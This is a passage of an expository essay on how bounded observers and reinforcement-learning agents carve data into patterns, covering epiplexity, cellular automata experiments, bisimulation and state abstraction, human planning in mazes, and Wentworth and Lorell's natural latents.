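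Suppose the frames that Brown and Jones bet on all come from one source, and the time limit is too short to run Brown's rule. The best program is then Jones's bar code. Raising the limit enough to run Brown's rule increases structure by the 200 bits of that rule and lowers the apparent randomness of each frame by about 565 bits, even though the frames have not changed.

For a secure generator that turns a random seed of k bits into n bits of output, Finzi and colleagues prove that any observer limited to polynomial time will find

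n − 2 − nε < H(output) ≤ n + c and S(output) ≤ c + nε.

Here c is a constant, and ε is the tiny advantage over guessing that an efficient test might have. To an efficient observer, the output therefore contains almost as much randomness as possible and almost no structure. If a 256-bit seed produces a million bits, this observer would count nearly a million bits of randomness, while an observer with unlimited computing power would count only 256.

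The proof turns any successful model of the generator's output into a test that detects the generator. Among truly random strings, at most one in 2ᵗ can have a code at least t bits shorter than the string. If a program gave the generator's output short codes more often than that, anyone could detect the generator by checking code lengths, which the definition of a secure generator rules out. The codes must therefore average about n bits. But a trivial program that treats all strings as equally likely has a total length, program plus average code, of n bits plus a constant. The best program's total can't be larger, so almost none of it can be structure.

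This corrects a weakness of Kolmogorov's structure function, which counts pseudorandom noise as pattern. It also makes structure depend on what an observer has been told. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, points out that a risk model can learn a great deal from a simulator of financial crises, but that the structure in the simulator's output can collapse for a learner who already has its code. Likewise, the theorem doesn't apply to someone who has Dennett's generator and seed.

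Much less has been proved about data with a lot of structure. Assuming that one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that some sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the length of the data. This lower bound grows very slowly, and the proof doesn't identify any such source. The evidence for large amounts of structure comes from experiments.

### Three rules for a row of cells

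No one can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much structure each one learns. The simpler of their two methods uses the training loss, which is the number of bits the network needs to encode each new symbol before learning from it. They add up the differences between the loss at each symbol and its final value. For example, if the loss starts 6 bits above its final value and falls steadily to it over 100,000 symbols, the estimate is 300,000 bits. Random data give an estimate of zero because the loss never falls. Simple data also give a low estimate, because the loss quickly reaches its final value. The more rigorous method counts the bits needed to train a second network to imitate the first.

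The simpler method usually gives a figure several times larger than the rigorous one, although the two tend to rank datasets similarly. Researchers are still working on methods that need less computation. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) builds estimators from the loss curve. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither original method naturally gives a signal that takes little computation and could guide a network during training.

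Finzi and colleagues tested the measure on elementary cellular automata, which are simpler relatives of the Game of Life. Each is a row of cells that are on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbors, so there are 256 possible rules. The networks received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later.

| Rule | What each cell does at every step | Estimated randomness | Estimated structure |
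|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Takes the opposite of its left neighbor's state | Low | Low |
| 30 | Takes the opposite of its left neighbor's state if it or its right neighbor is on, and otherwise copies its left neighbor | High | Low |
| 54 | Switches if at least one neighbor is on, and otherwise stays the same | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, each step moves the row one cell to the right and reverses every state. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out, and the networks quickly learned that the row had only moved. They made no progress with rule 30. With rule 54 they improved slowly and kept improving as they used more computation. Three rules of almost the same length led to very different combinations of randomness and structure.

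Applying rule 30 to 64 cells for 48 steps takes 3,072 updates, few enough to do by hand in an afternoon. Finzi and colleagues describe the rule's rows as inherently intractable to predict with limited computation, which is too strong for rows this small. A short program could compute them easily within the budgets that the networks used, leaving no randomness. By the strict definition, then, all three rules should produce very little of either quantity. But the definition also allows a narrower set of programs, and the results make sense if the observer is a transformer that must answer without working through the steps.

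Another experiment with rule 30 shows that an observer may need knowledge that the process behind the data never used. The networks had to predict rows of 32 cells after only four steps, but with up to five cells of the starting row hidden. With five cells hidden, there are 32 possible starting rows, and a network has to infer which of them fits the part of the final row it has already seen. The networks predicted as well as the missing cells allowed, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, and the estimated structure grew too. The program that made the rows only ran the rule forward, without inferring anything. Finzi and colleagues compare this to a murder mystery, whose author can choose the murderer first, while readers must work out the answer from the evidence.

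### How structure rises and then falls

In the experiment most relevant to more capable observers, Finzi and colleagues returned to rule 54, ran it for 64 steps and compared two ways of predicting the last row. Direct networks predicted it in one go, while step-by-step networks wrote out every fourth row along the way, making 16 shorter predictions. The extra rows counted toward the step-by-step networks' computing time and description length.

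The short predictions are much easier. After four steps, a cell's state depends on nine cells of the earlier row, which have 512 possible combinations of states. After 64 steps, it can depend on the whole row. Finzi and colleagues also tried networks that wrote out every eighth row. Each cell then depends on 17 earlier cells, which have 131,072 possible combinations. These networks did no better than the direct ones.

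With small computing budgets, direct networks gave the shortest total description. As the budget grew, this total fell and the estimated structure rose. At a certain budget, step-by-step networks began to give the shortest description, and both the total and the estimated structure dropped abruptly.

Finzi and colleagues attribute the rise to the shortcuts a direct network needs. It can't apply the rule 64 times, so it has to learn which groups of cells persist and move, like gliders in the Game of Life, and what happens when they collide. To predict more accurately, it has to recognize more kinds of objects and collisions, which takes a longer program. A step-by-step network with enough computation needs only the rule, which fits in a sentence. With too little computation, a step-by-step network does worse than a direct one, probably because it can't complete all the steps.

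This explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured only how many bits the networks absorbed, not whether those bits describe moving objects. The researchers also contributed to the drop by giving the step-by-step networks the intermediate rows during training. A network that saw only the first and last rows would have had to learn without help to calculate the rows in between. The drop therefore shows that the simpler solution becomes the better one above a certain budget, but not that an observer with such a budget will find it unaided.

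Finzi and colleagues use the same contrast to define emergence. They imagine two observers, one with far more time to compute than the other. Both need about the same amount of structure to predict the system one step ahead. To predict many steps ahead, the observer with less time needs more structure, and the gap grows without limit as the system gets larger. They have not proved that the Game of Life meets this definition, and they expect a proof to be difficult because a small change to the rule can destroy the gliders.

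### Whether a more capable observer needs more patterns or fewer

The experiment suggests that an observer with much more computing power than people should find richer higher-level patterns than we do, as long as it still lacks the power to simulate what it is observing. If it has enough power for the simulation, it may need no higher-level patterns at all, like the Martians who track every particle on Wall Street.

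Finzi and colleagues expect the first outcome for natural data such as text and images. They regard rule 54 as an unusual case because an observer can reach its simple solution. A simulation of the basic laws of physics might also provide a short description of the natural world, but it would probably take more computation than any physically possible observer could perform. An observer that can't run the simulation has to rely on shortcuts, and it can learn more of them with more computation.

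Their calculations from the training records of language models fit this expectation. When computation is scarce, ten times as much of it increases the estimated structure by about 55 percent. For a fixed amount of text, the structure eventually levels off. Their formula gives a limit of about 11 gigabytes for a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), roughly 3 percent of the total description, and ten times as much text would raise the limit about fivefold. A more capable observer would therefore need more data as well as more computation to keep finding new patterns. But the calculations assume that the benefits of larger models and more data diminish smoothly, which excludes sudden drops like the one for rule 54. Because they assume that no simpler solution comes within reach, they can't be evidence that none will.

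The argument about physics is more persuasive, though it applies better to some subjects than to others. Ancient Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from a cycle of about 18 years. Astronomers today calculate the positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon from the laws of motion and no longer need the cycle, although it is still real. They replaced a higher-level pattern with a simulation, without having to simulate atoms. A very capable AI system might do the same for other subjects in which a modest simulation is enough. People are much harder to simulate, so a system that predicts them will need higher-level patterns of some kind.

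Those patterns could relate to ours in two ways. A richer description might contain the human one and add to it, as Brown's contains Jones's, leaving human words accurate but incomplete. Or it might divide up behavior differently from the start. Finzi and colleagues' account of rule 54, in which a network recognizes more and more kinds of moving objects, resembles the first possibility, but they didn't examine whether larger networks kept the patterns smaller ones had found.

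### What epiplexity does not measure

An estimate of epiplexity depends on the type of network, how it was trained and how well the researchers chose the settings. Finzi and colleagues think these choices rarely change the order of datasets whose estimates are far apart. But their results for rule 54 show that the choice can have a larger effect. Above a certain compute budget, the estimated structure is high or low depending on whether the network may write out intermediate rows. How much structure a person can find in data can likewise depend on whether they have pencil and paper.

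The measure also doesn't show what the structure is useful for. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games in two formats. One gave the moves first and then the final position, which follows from the moves by simple bookkeeping. The other gave the final position first, so the networks had to work out which moves could have led to it. For the same games, the second format produced more apparent randomness and, with more computation, more structure. The researchers then briefly trained both kinds of network on two new tasks. With the additional structure, the networks that had seen the position first were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at finding the best move in chess puzzles.

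An observer's interests affect epiplexity only through the choice of data. Someone who wants to predict Y from X can use a conditional version, which measures the structure needed for that prediction. Otherwise, every bit of the data counts equally. A full record of the four kinds of berries would have the same epiplexity for the eater and the dyer if they had the same computing power, even though each would need only part of the structure.

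Epiplexity also measures only how much structure an observer can extract. Two observers could extract the same number of bits from the same data and still group the data differently, as two textbooks of equal length can explain a subject in different terms. Comparing the observers' epiplexity would not show whether either could understand the other's categories.

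## How rewards decide which differences between states matter

Both the cautious berry eater and the bolder one want to predict illness, so mutual information could not distinguish them, but rewards can. Suppose a harmless berry earns 1 point and an illness takes away 9. A berry with a chance p of causing illness then earns 1 − 10p points on average, which is positive only if p is below 10 percent, the cautious eater's limit. If an illness took away only 1 point, the limit would be 50 percent, and the eater could treat blue berries like white ones.

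Eating a berry is a single choice, but many actions also affect which choices come next. Researchers usually describe problems of this kind as Markov decision processes. Such a process has a set of possible situations, called states, and a set of actions. The agent is whatever chooses the actions, and its policy is its rule for choosing them. For every state and action, the process specifies a reward and the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that the reward and probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts nine-tenths as much as an immediate one, and one point at every step forever, starting immediately, adds up to 10 points.

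A state abstraction groups states that an agent treats as the same. In an example from *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an agent has to walk to the exit at the far end of a wide, empty hallway. If the floor is a grid 10 squares across and 50 long, the agent can be in 500 places. Its sideways position doesn't affect how soon it gets out, so it can work with 50 groups, one for each distance from the exit.

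### Four states and three rewards

Bisimulation is a strict standard for deciding which states an agent may group together. Two states are equivalent if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to equivalent states. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) gives the two conditions for states s₁ and s₂ as

R(s₁,a) = R(s₂,a) and Σ T(s′|s₁,a) = Σ T(s′|s₂,a).

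R is the reward and T is the probability of moving to a next state s′. Both conditions must hold for every action a, and the second must also hold for every group, with each sum taken over the states s′ in that group. Because the definition uses the groups it is meant to produce, a computer finds them in steps. It first groups states that earn the same rewards. It then splits any group whose members differ in their probabilities of moving into each group, and repeats this until no group needs splitting.

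Suppose an agent is on the left or right side of a room that contains a lamp. It can go left or right, and the lamp stays on or off whatever the agent does. This gives four states, and how they are grouped depends on what earns points.

| What earns a point at each step | Groups of equivalent states |
|---|---|
| Being on the right | Right; left |
| A lit lamp | Lamp on; lamp off |
| Each of these, added together | All four states separate |

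In the last row, an agent on the right with the lamp off and an agent on the left with the lamp on each earn 1 point. But if both go right, the first still earns 1 point while the second now earns 2, so their states are not equivalent.

An agent with the first reward and an agent with the second would describe the same room using no categories in common, and neither would be mistaken. An agent with both interests has to make both distinctions. The number of groups an agent needs grows quickly with the number of interests. In a world with 20 independent on-off features, an agent that cares about one feature needs two groups of states, while an agent that has to predict a separate reward for each feature needs 2²⁰, or about a million. Any other agent with the same 20 interests needs exactly the same groups.

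Adding rewards together can restore some of the freedom. If the room had two lamps, each worth a point when lit, there would be eight states but only six groups, because the agent would need to know how many lamps were lit but not which ones. Wider interests therefore push agents toward the same categories most strongly when the agents must track each interest separately.

### From the whole model to the best action

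Bisimulation preserves everything that could affect future rewards, which is more than an agent needs to act well. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, summarizes a hierarchy of five kinds of abstraction that they published in 2006. Each kind preserves less than the one before it.

| What states in a group must share | What the agent can no longer tell apart |
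|---|---|
| Rewards and probabilities of moving to each group (bisimulation) | Details that never affect rewards |
| The value of each action under every policy | Different timings of reward with the same total value |
| The value of each action if the agent acts optimally afterward | States that differ only if the agent later acts badly |
| The best action and its value | Small and disastrous mistakes |
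| The best action | Good and bad situations |

With γ = 0.9, for instance, 9 points now have the same value as 10 points one step later. The second kind of abstraction can group a state that gives 9 points now with one that gives 10 points a step later, although bisimulation puts them in separate groups.

The third kind can produce categories as odd as Hirsch's "gricular". Suppose that being on the right still earns 1 point per step but a lit lamp earns only 0.1. For an agent on the right with the lamp off, going right is worth 10 points and going left is worth 9.1. The two actions have exactly these same values for an agent on the left with the lamp on. The agent can therefore use a single category for "on the right in the dark or on the left in the light" without losing any reward. No person would have a word for this category, and its two states share neither a position nor a lamp setting.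 The match is exact only when a lit lamp earns 0.1, but an agent that tolerated small errors could also use the category when the lamp's reward was close to that.

Walsh and his co-authors report that an agent can plan with any of the first four kinds of abstraction and still find a policy that is optimal in the original problem. This can fail with the fifth. For example, suppose one door leads to a room with ten coins and another to a room with one. The fifth kind allows an agent to group the two rooms because the best action in both is to pick up the coins. An agent that plans with the rooms grouped has no reason to choose one door over the other. It could still follow the best policy with this grouping, but it may not find that policy by planning.

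In Q-learning, an agent estimates the value of each action and adjusts its estimates after every experience. With the first three kinds of abstraction, the estimates settle on values that lead to optimal choices. With the fourth, they may never settle unless the agent keeps its behavior fixed while it learns, and with the fifth, they can settle on values that lead to poor choices.

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the differences between kinds of abstraction with a small grid in which an agent has a horizontal position, a vertical position, a color and a counter. Two of its four actions raise the color or the counter, and the penalty for raising the color grows with the color's current value. The counter never matters. An abstraction that preserves the optimal value of every action has to keep the color, because the color determines the penalty for one of the bad actions. Preserving the best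 action and its value requires only the two positions, and preserving just the best action requires only the horizontal position. But an agent that planned using only the horizontal position would get a worse policy.

In the four-state room, an agent rewarded for being on the right should always go right, and so should an agent rewarded for both position and lamp. If each agent needs only a policy, which is the lowest level of the hierarchy, it can treat all four states as one. Wider interests force an agent to make finer distinctions only when it has to predict or compare outcomes, or when its interests call for different actions in different states.

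### How much value an approximate grouping can lose

Two situations are rarely identical in every way that affects reward. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore allow an agent to group states that are nearly the same. In one version, states can belong to the same group if the optimal value of each action differs between them by no more than a tolerance ε. If no reward is below 0 or above 1, an agent that plans with such groups loses at most

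2ε/(1 − γ)²

points of value from any starting state. This is the observer's noise tolerance, measured in reward instead of wrong dots.

With γ = 0.9, the highest possible value is 10 points, and a tolerance of 0.01 guarantees a loss of no more than 2. With γ = 0.99, the same tolerance gives a bound of 200, which guarantees nothing because the highest possible value is only 100. An agent that plans further ahead needs a much smaller tolerance for the same guarantee, because a small error can affect many later choices. Abel and colleagues prove a looser bound for grouping states by similar rewards and transition probabilities, which also grows with the number of states because small errors in many probabilities can add up.

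These are worst-case limits, and the actual loss may be far smaller. Suppose an agent earns 0.999 points per step for being on the right of the room and 0.001 for a lit lamp. The lamp changes the value of every action by 0.01, so an agent that tolerates differences of that size can ignore it. The bound allows for a loss of 2 points, but the agent loses nothing, because it should go right whether or not the lamp is on.

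Approximation also allows two agents with the same rewards and tolerance to group states differently. If three states have values of 5.00, 5.01 and 5.02, an agent with a tolerance of 0.01 can group the first two or the last two, but not all three. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* lists a version that avoids this ambiguity by rounding values to fixed intervals, but then someone has to decide where the intervals begin. It also cites a proof that finding the smallest set of groups is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Agents with limited time will often have to accept the first adequate grouping they find.

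Memory also limits how many differences between states an agent can track. In 2019 David Abel and other researchers studied an agent that learns from an expert's demonstrations, using rate-distortion theory, which relates the length of a description to its errors. The rate is the number of bits the agent keeps about its state, and the distortion reflects how far its choices depart from the expert's. An agent that can keep fewer bits has to merge more states, starting with those in which the expert behaves most alike.

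Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, asks when a learner should move to a finer grouping. An infant learning to walk seems to begin with a rough version of the problem, such as staying upright and reaching a parent, and to refine it later. Rosas proves that

error in value ≤ (learning error + abstraction error)/(1 − γ).

The learning error measures how far the agent still is from solving the simplified problem, and the abstraction error measures how much error the simplification itself can add. While the learning error is large, grouping states more finely would help little. Once the learning error falls to about the size of the abstraction error, further practice with the same groups brings little benefit, and the agent should refine them.

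Rosas compresses actions as well as states. To walk, an agent has to move its right leg when the left one is on the ground, and its left leg when the right one is. If it groups these two commands as one action, "advance the free leg", it can also group the two situations. In small test problems, agents came close to optimal performance after discarding much of the information about states and actions. If real learners follow a similar rule, a novice and an expert with the same aims will use different categories because one has practiced more.

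### Models that only have to get values right

An agent that plans needs a model of what its actions will do. Engineers usually train such a model to predict observations as accurately as possible. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) argues that an agent with limited capacity should instead learn a model that is useful for planning.

Planning methods estimate the value of a state by repeatedly applying the Bellman update, which adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of what comes next. Two models are value equivalent, for given sets of policies and possible value estimates, if they produce the same updates for all of them. Suppose an action really leads to a state worth 10 points half the time and to one worth 8 the other half. A model in which it always leads to a state worth 9 gives the same update. An observer who wanted to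 predict the next state would reject this model as wrong, but the agent plans just as well with it.

The more policies and value estimates such a model has to support, the fewer details it can omit or distort. If it is used only by an agent rewarded for being on the right of the room, it can omit the lamp or even have it flicker at random. To give correct updates for every possible policy and assignment of values to states, it would need the true probabilities and the true average rewards.

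*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) argues that ordinary methods of learning a model may devote capacity to irrelevant aspects of the environment because they ignore how the model will be used. Grimm argues that value equivalence helps to explain the success of several programs, including MuZero, which DeepMind built to play chess, Go and video games using a model the program learned itself. Such a system can play very well without its model containing anything that corresponds to what people see on the screen.

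### Networks that learn to ignore a background

Testing these ideas on images is harder than testing them on a room with four states, because nobody can list all possible images. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) introduced deep bisimulation for control (DBC), which trains a network to encode images as lists of numbers, so that the distance between two codes reflects how much the situations differ in reward and in what is likely to follow. The researchers trained agents to control simulated bodies with and without irrelevant distractions. They compared DBC with methods that learn to reconstruct the whole image, and expected DBC to cope much better with the distractions.

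Early results encouraged many researchers to develop similar methods, but later tests have been less favorable to DBC. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) compared DBC and four related methods with two simpler ones that learn no such distance, using 370 combinations of task and distraction. DBC did worst overall, while the simpler methods did well and often beat some of the more elaborate ones. The gray video backgrounds used in earlier studies were barely more difficult than a plain background.

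Luo and colleagues also measured directly how well the networks filtered out noise. They compared the average distance between codes for the same situation under different noise to the average distance between codes for randomly chosen observations. A separate encoder trained only to learn the distances filtered out some noise, but less than one trained to predict its own next code. Adding the distances to that prediction task generally brought no further improvement.

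This counts against one way of approximating bisimulation more than against bisimulation itself. DeepMDP, one of the strong simpler methods, trains a network to predict the next reward and its own next code. These two predictions are practical versions of the two conditions in the definition. In one task with noisy measurements, where a simulated finger had to turn an object, DeepMDP averaged 926 points out of 1,000 and DBC averaged 96, after both were given the same adjustment to keep their codes on a stable scale. In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) identify two faults in the usual distance. The distance defines differences in reward too loosely to separate some situations, and it gives fixed weights to present rewards and future states, although their importance varies with the task and the stage of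 training. They propose a revised distance that corrects both faults.

*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents VIBES, a method that doesn't use distances. It trains one network to predict the next code from the current code and action, and a second network to predict it from everything the agent has seen. If the second network predicts better, the current code must lack something relevant, and training changes the encoder to reduce the gap. The code also has to predict rewards, but it doesn't have to reconstruct the image.

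Freed and colleagues tested VIBES on six tasks in which videos played behind a simulated body, the body's color changed and the camera moved. VIBES averaged 701 points on backgrounds it had not seen in training, compared with 277 for DreamerV3, which reconstructs images, and 68 for DBC. When the researchers kept their own design but made it reconstruct images, the average fell to 417. Much of the advantage therefore came from what they trained the network to predict.

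Rewards determine which differences an agent can safely ignore, but they explain only part of this success. A code that recorded everything the agent had ever seen would also satisfy the conditions for bisimulation, because the definition allows an agent to drop details but does not require it to. Freed and colleagues point out that the code's limited capacity pushes the agent to discard the background.

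A second experiment shows how two successful agents can group the same scenes differently. A simulated robot arm had to lift a cube or turn a faucet in front of one of 88 photographed interiors. For each image, the researchers found the five images from other attempts whose codes were most similar. In the cube task, 41 percent of these neighbors shared the image's background for DreamerV3, compared with 8 percent for VIBES. A code unaffected by the background would have scored about 1 percent. DreamerV3 largely organized the images by room, and VIBES by the positions of the gripper and cube. Yet the two agents' scores did not differ to a statistically significant degree on either task.

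DreamerV3 could keep track of the rooms because it was about three times as large. This version had 10.5 million parameters, and a smaller one with fewer than 700,000 scored much lower on both tasks. An agent with ample resources can therefore keep irrelevant details and still do as well as one that ignores them, so equal success at a task is weak evidence that two systems, or a system and a person, divide up the world in the same way.

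VIBES also appeared to find a simplification that the simulator's description of the scene leaves out. In a task where a jointed arm reaches for a target, the simulator records the joint angles and the target's position. The network gave similar codes to scenes that looked different but could be matched by rotating the arm and target together around the center. The same movements solve the task in all of these scenes, so their absolute orientation doesn't matter. People can easily understand this grouping once someone points it out, but that may not be true of every category that helps an agent earn rewards.

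### People planning in mazes

People also leave things out when they plan. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) asked 161 people to move a dot through twelve mazes on a screen. Every maze had the same plus-shaped walls, but the start, the goal and the seven other obstacles varied. Participants could see the whole maze from the beginning, so if they left an obstacle out of their plans, it wasn't because they couldn't see it.

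The researchers calculated which obstacles an ideal planner with limited attention would consider. Each move costs 1 point, and so does each obstacle that the planner takes into account:

value of a simplification = value of the resulting plan − number of obstacles considered.

The plan is based on the simplified maze but scored in the real one, where an ignored obstacle still blocks the way. An obstacle is therefore worth considering only if ignoring it would add more than one move on average. Seven obstacles allow 128 possible simplifications, and the researchers calculated the value of each.

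After every maze, participants rated on an eight-point scale how aware they had been of each obstacle. The model's predictions were closely related to these ratings. Ho and colleagues also divided the 84 obstacles into those the ideal planner would probably consider and those it would probably ignore. This division matched high and low awareness far more often than chance would explain.

Another experiment tested whether people simply notice whatever lies near their route, using mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best path but important for choosing it. The 78 participants had to plan in advance because the obstacles disappeared after the first move. They then had to say which of two obstacles had been in the maze. The model predicted how often they were right and how confident they were.

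The researchers also checked whether looking at a maze or moving through it could explain the results. One group of 88 people looked at the same patterns while doing an unrelated task. Another group of 80 followed markers along an earlier participant's route, so they made the same moves without planning them. Even after the researchers accounted for what these two groups remembered, the model helped explain what the planners remembered. In another version, obstacles appeared only when participants moved the mouse over them. People were more likely to inspect the obstacles that were important in the model, and looked at them for longer.

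This is good evidence that people concentrate on details that affect their plans, and that they choose those details again for each problem. Their simplifications are coarser than bisimulation would allow. Bisimulation has to preserve any obstacle that affects the journey from at least one square in the maze, but someone with a fixed starting point can ignore obstacles that no sensible route comes near. Like a value-equivalent model, their picture of the maze is false, because it shows open floor where there is an obstacle, but it leads to a good plan.

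The experiments do not show how people find these simplifications. The researchers tried every combination of obstacles, which would take more effort than planning in the full maze, so people must have some quicker method. A planner with more attention available would put less weight on keeping the number of obstacles low, and would include more of them. A capable AI system might therefore plan with all seven obstacles where a person used three, even if reaching the goal was the only aim for both.

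### When the reward changes

An agent that discards everything irrelevant to its reward may lack information it needs if the reward changes. Suppose the agent in the four-state room has learned to encode only its position, and its owner now wants it to go left whenever the lamp is on. The agent can't do this by choosing different actions for its existing categories, because each category includes both lamp settings. It first has to learn to encode whether the lamp is on.

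A value-equivalent model can fail less obviously when the rewards change. In the earlier example, the action leads to states worth 10 and 8, while the model predicts a state worth 9. If new rewards reduced the 8 to 0 and left the other two values unchanged, the action would be worth 5 on average, but the model would still predict 9. The agent would choose the action expecting more reward than it would get on average. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that VIBES has the same basic limitation, because it learns its code for a single reward and has to relearn it when the reward changes.

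A cautious remedy is to prepare for several rewards at once. Walsh and colleagues propose a method that examines a sample of tasks and keeps every feature that at least one of them needs. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* describes abstractions with statistical guarantees for a distribution of tasks. Both methods rely on future tasks resembling past ones. Walsh and colleagues warn that their method may drop a necessary feature if the sample is small or the new task is unusual. Both methods also lose some of the benefit of abstraction as the tasks become more varied. In the room with the lamp, for example, an agent that has to be ready for either reward must keep all four states. Mathematicians have proved related results about how much of its environment an agent must model to pursue many different goals.

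The alternative is to learn about the world without rewards and work out what matters later. Freed and colleagues contrast their method with DreamerV4, which first learns from large amounts of unlabeled video. When someone asks about the lamp, an agent trained this way already includes it in its description and only needs to learn what it is now worth. This approach requires a much larger model and much more data. A self-driving car trained to predict every pixel, for example, would use some of its capacity to predict the leaves on nearby trees.

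An agent that learns without rewards still has to choose which differences matter. If every reward in the room were zero, all four states would be equivalent under bisimulation, and the agent would have nothing to learn. Something else has to replace the reward, and many systems use the accuracy of a predicted image. An error in a large moving background then counts more than an error in a small target, whatever the agent's later task. In the task where an arm reaches for a target, DreamerV3 scored 332 points and VIBES scored 930.

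The maze experiments suggest a way to combine the two approaches. People could see the whole maze, so they could simplify it differently as soon as the goal changed, without relearning how to perceive it. An AI system with a broad description of the world could likewise use a few categories for each task and return to the full description for the next. It would also have more in common with people than an agent trained for a single reward would, because it could still represent details that its current plan ignored. But participants were less able to recall obstacles that had been irrelevant to their plans, even though they had seen them moments earlier.

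## Mathematical results on the patterns different observers must share

Agents with different rewards can divide a room with only four states into categories that have nothing in common. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks observers of the physical world have much less freedom. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, only a small part of the information about most systems matters to anything far away. The Sun contains roughly 10⁵⁷ atoms, for example, but its mass and position are nearly all that matters for Neptune's orbit. The hypothesis adds that people's usual high-level concepts summarize this far-reaching information, and that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same ones. If so, AI systems would already have many of the concepts people use to instruct them.

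As evidence, Wentworth and his co-author David Lorell point out that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out the things it was likely to refer to before they heard it. But babies have similar brains, so this is weak evidence about other kinds of minds. Wentworth and Lorell also cite similarities between neural networks, which researchers have since measured in more detail.

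*Natural Abstractions*, a critique of Wentworth's research, separates the hypothesis from the claim that a particular mathematical definition describes these abstractions. This matters because a theorem about variables that satisfy a definition can be correct even if few human concepts satisfy it.

### Two models with the same predictions

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some data but explain them differently. Each uses latent variables, quantities that help explain the data without being part of them, such as the bias of a coin. Quine argued that theories with different internal structures can make the same predictions, so Alice's variable might have nothing to do with Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever variable he has chosen.

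The results apply to data divided into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable mediates between the parts if, for someone who knows its value, neither part gives any further information about the other. A variable is redundant if an observer can work it out from either part alone. For example, the color of a bicycle frame is redundant across small patches of a photograph of the frame, because any patch shows the color.

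A natural latent is a variable with both properties. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes very close to being one. An observer can measure it at either end of the container and, once they know it, can learn almost nothing more about the molecules at one end from those at the other.

The central theorem is that any variable that mediates between the parts determines every variable that is redundant across them. If M mediates between X₁ and X₂, then the two parts are independent given M. But if R is redundant, calculating it from X₁ or from X₂ always gives the same answer. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither can vary, so R has just one possible value for each value of M.

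If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of any variable that Bob could use to explain how the parts are related. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, each variable determines the other.

No weaker condition would give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use a complete record of X₁ as his variable, because someone who has that record learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. He could also use a complete record of X₂. Alice's variable is a function of each record only if she can work it out from either part alone, which is the definition of redundancy.

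The theorem shows that Bob's information is enough to recover Alice's concept, but not that he uses it. If he memorizes the state of every molecule at one end of the container, his variable determines the temperature even if he has never thought of calculating it. He is like Dennett's Martians, who have all the information about a stock order but no reason to recognize it as one.

Wentworth and Lorell give an informal argument for the stronger conclusion. A natural latent contains the least information of any variable that mediates, so a system that can pass on only a little information will tend to use it. It also contains the most information of any redundant variable, which makes it useful to a system that can't rely on any single input. An observer with a huge memory and excellent sensors needs these advantages less.

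### A coin with an unknown bias

Exact natural latents are very rare. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* gives the example of two people who each have a copy of one fair coin toss. The result of the toss is a natural latent that carries one bit of information. If there is a 1 percent chance that a fresh toss has replaced one of the copies, the copies still share about 0.955 bits, but there is no informative variable that both people can work out with certainty, because every combination of results is possible.

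Useful theorems therefore have to allow for errors, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits. The mediation error is the information that the parts still give about each other when someone knows M. The redundancy errors are the amounts of uncertainty about R that remain after seeing one part. These errors limit how uncertain someone who knows M can be about R:

H(R|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂).

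*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves the theorem algebraically and notes that almost the same derivation works with Kolmogorov complexity in place of entropy. So the result can apply to single objects, such as Dennett's frames, as well as to sources with known probabilities.

Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which Carol tosses a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether most of the tosses were heads, and then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. At the start, she considers every bias equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because the tosses are independent for anyone who knows it. The majority result is almost redundant, because the batches give different results only about 2 percent of the time, usually when the chance of heads is within about three percentage points of one half. On average, someone who has seen only the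 second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first.

Wentworth and Lorell's general bound includes the larger redundancy error twice, so by that bound someone who knows the bias has at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The formula above lowers this limit to 0.058 bits, because the first batch reveals its own majority without error. An observer who thinks in terms of exact biases can therefore understand one who knows only "heads coins" and "tails coins".

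But neither observer has a natural latent. The batches share about 3.9 bits of information, because if one has 700 heads, the other will probably have about 700 too. The majority result leaves about 2.9 of those bits unexplained. Carol could sort the first batch into one of ten equal bands by its share of heads, which would leave about 1 bit unexplained. But someone who saw only the second batch would have about 0.44 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's band, because more coins have a bias close to a boundary. Finer bands explain more of the shared information, but two people with separate evidence are less likely to agree on them, so the best number of bands depends on which errors they can tolerate.

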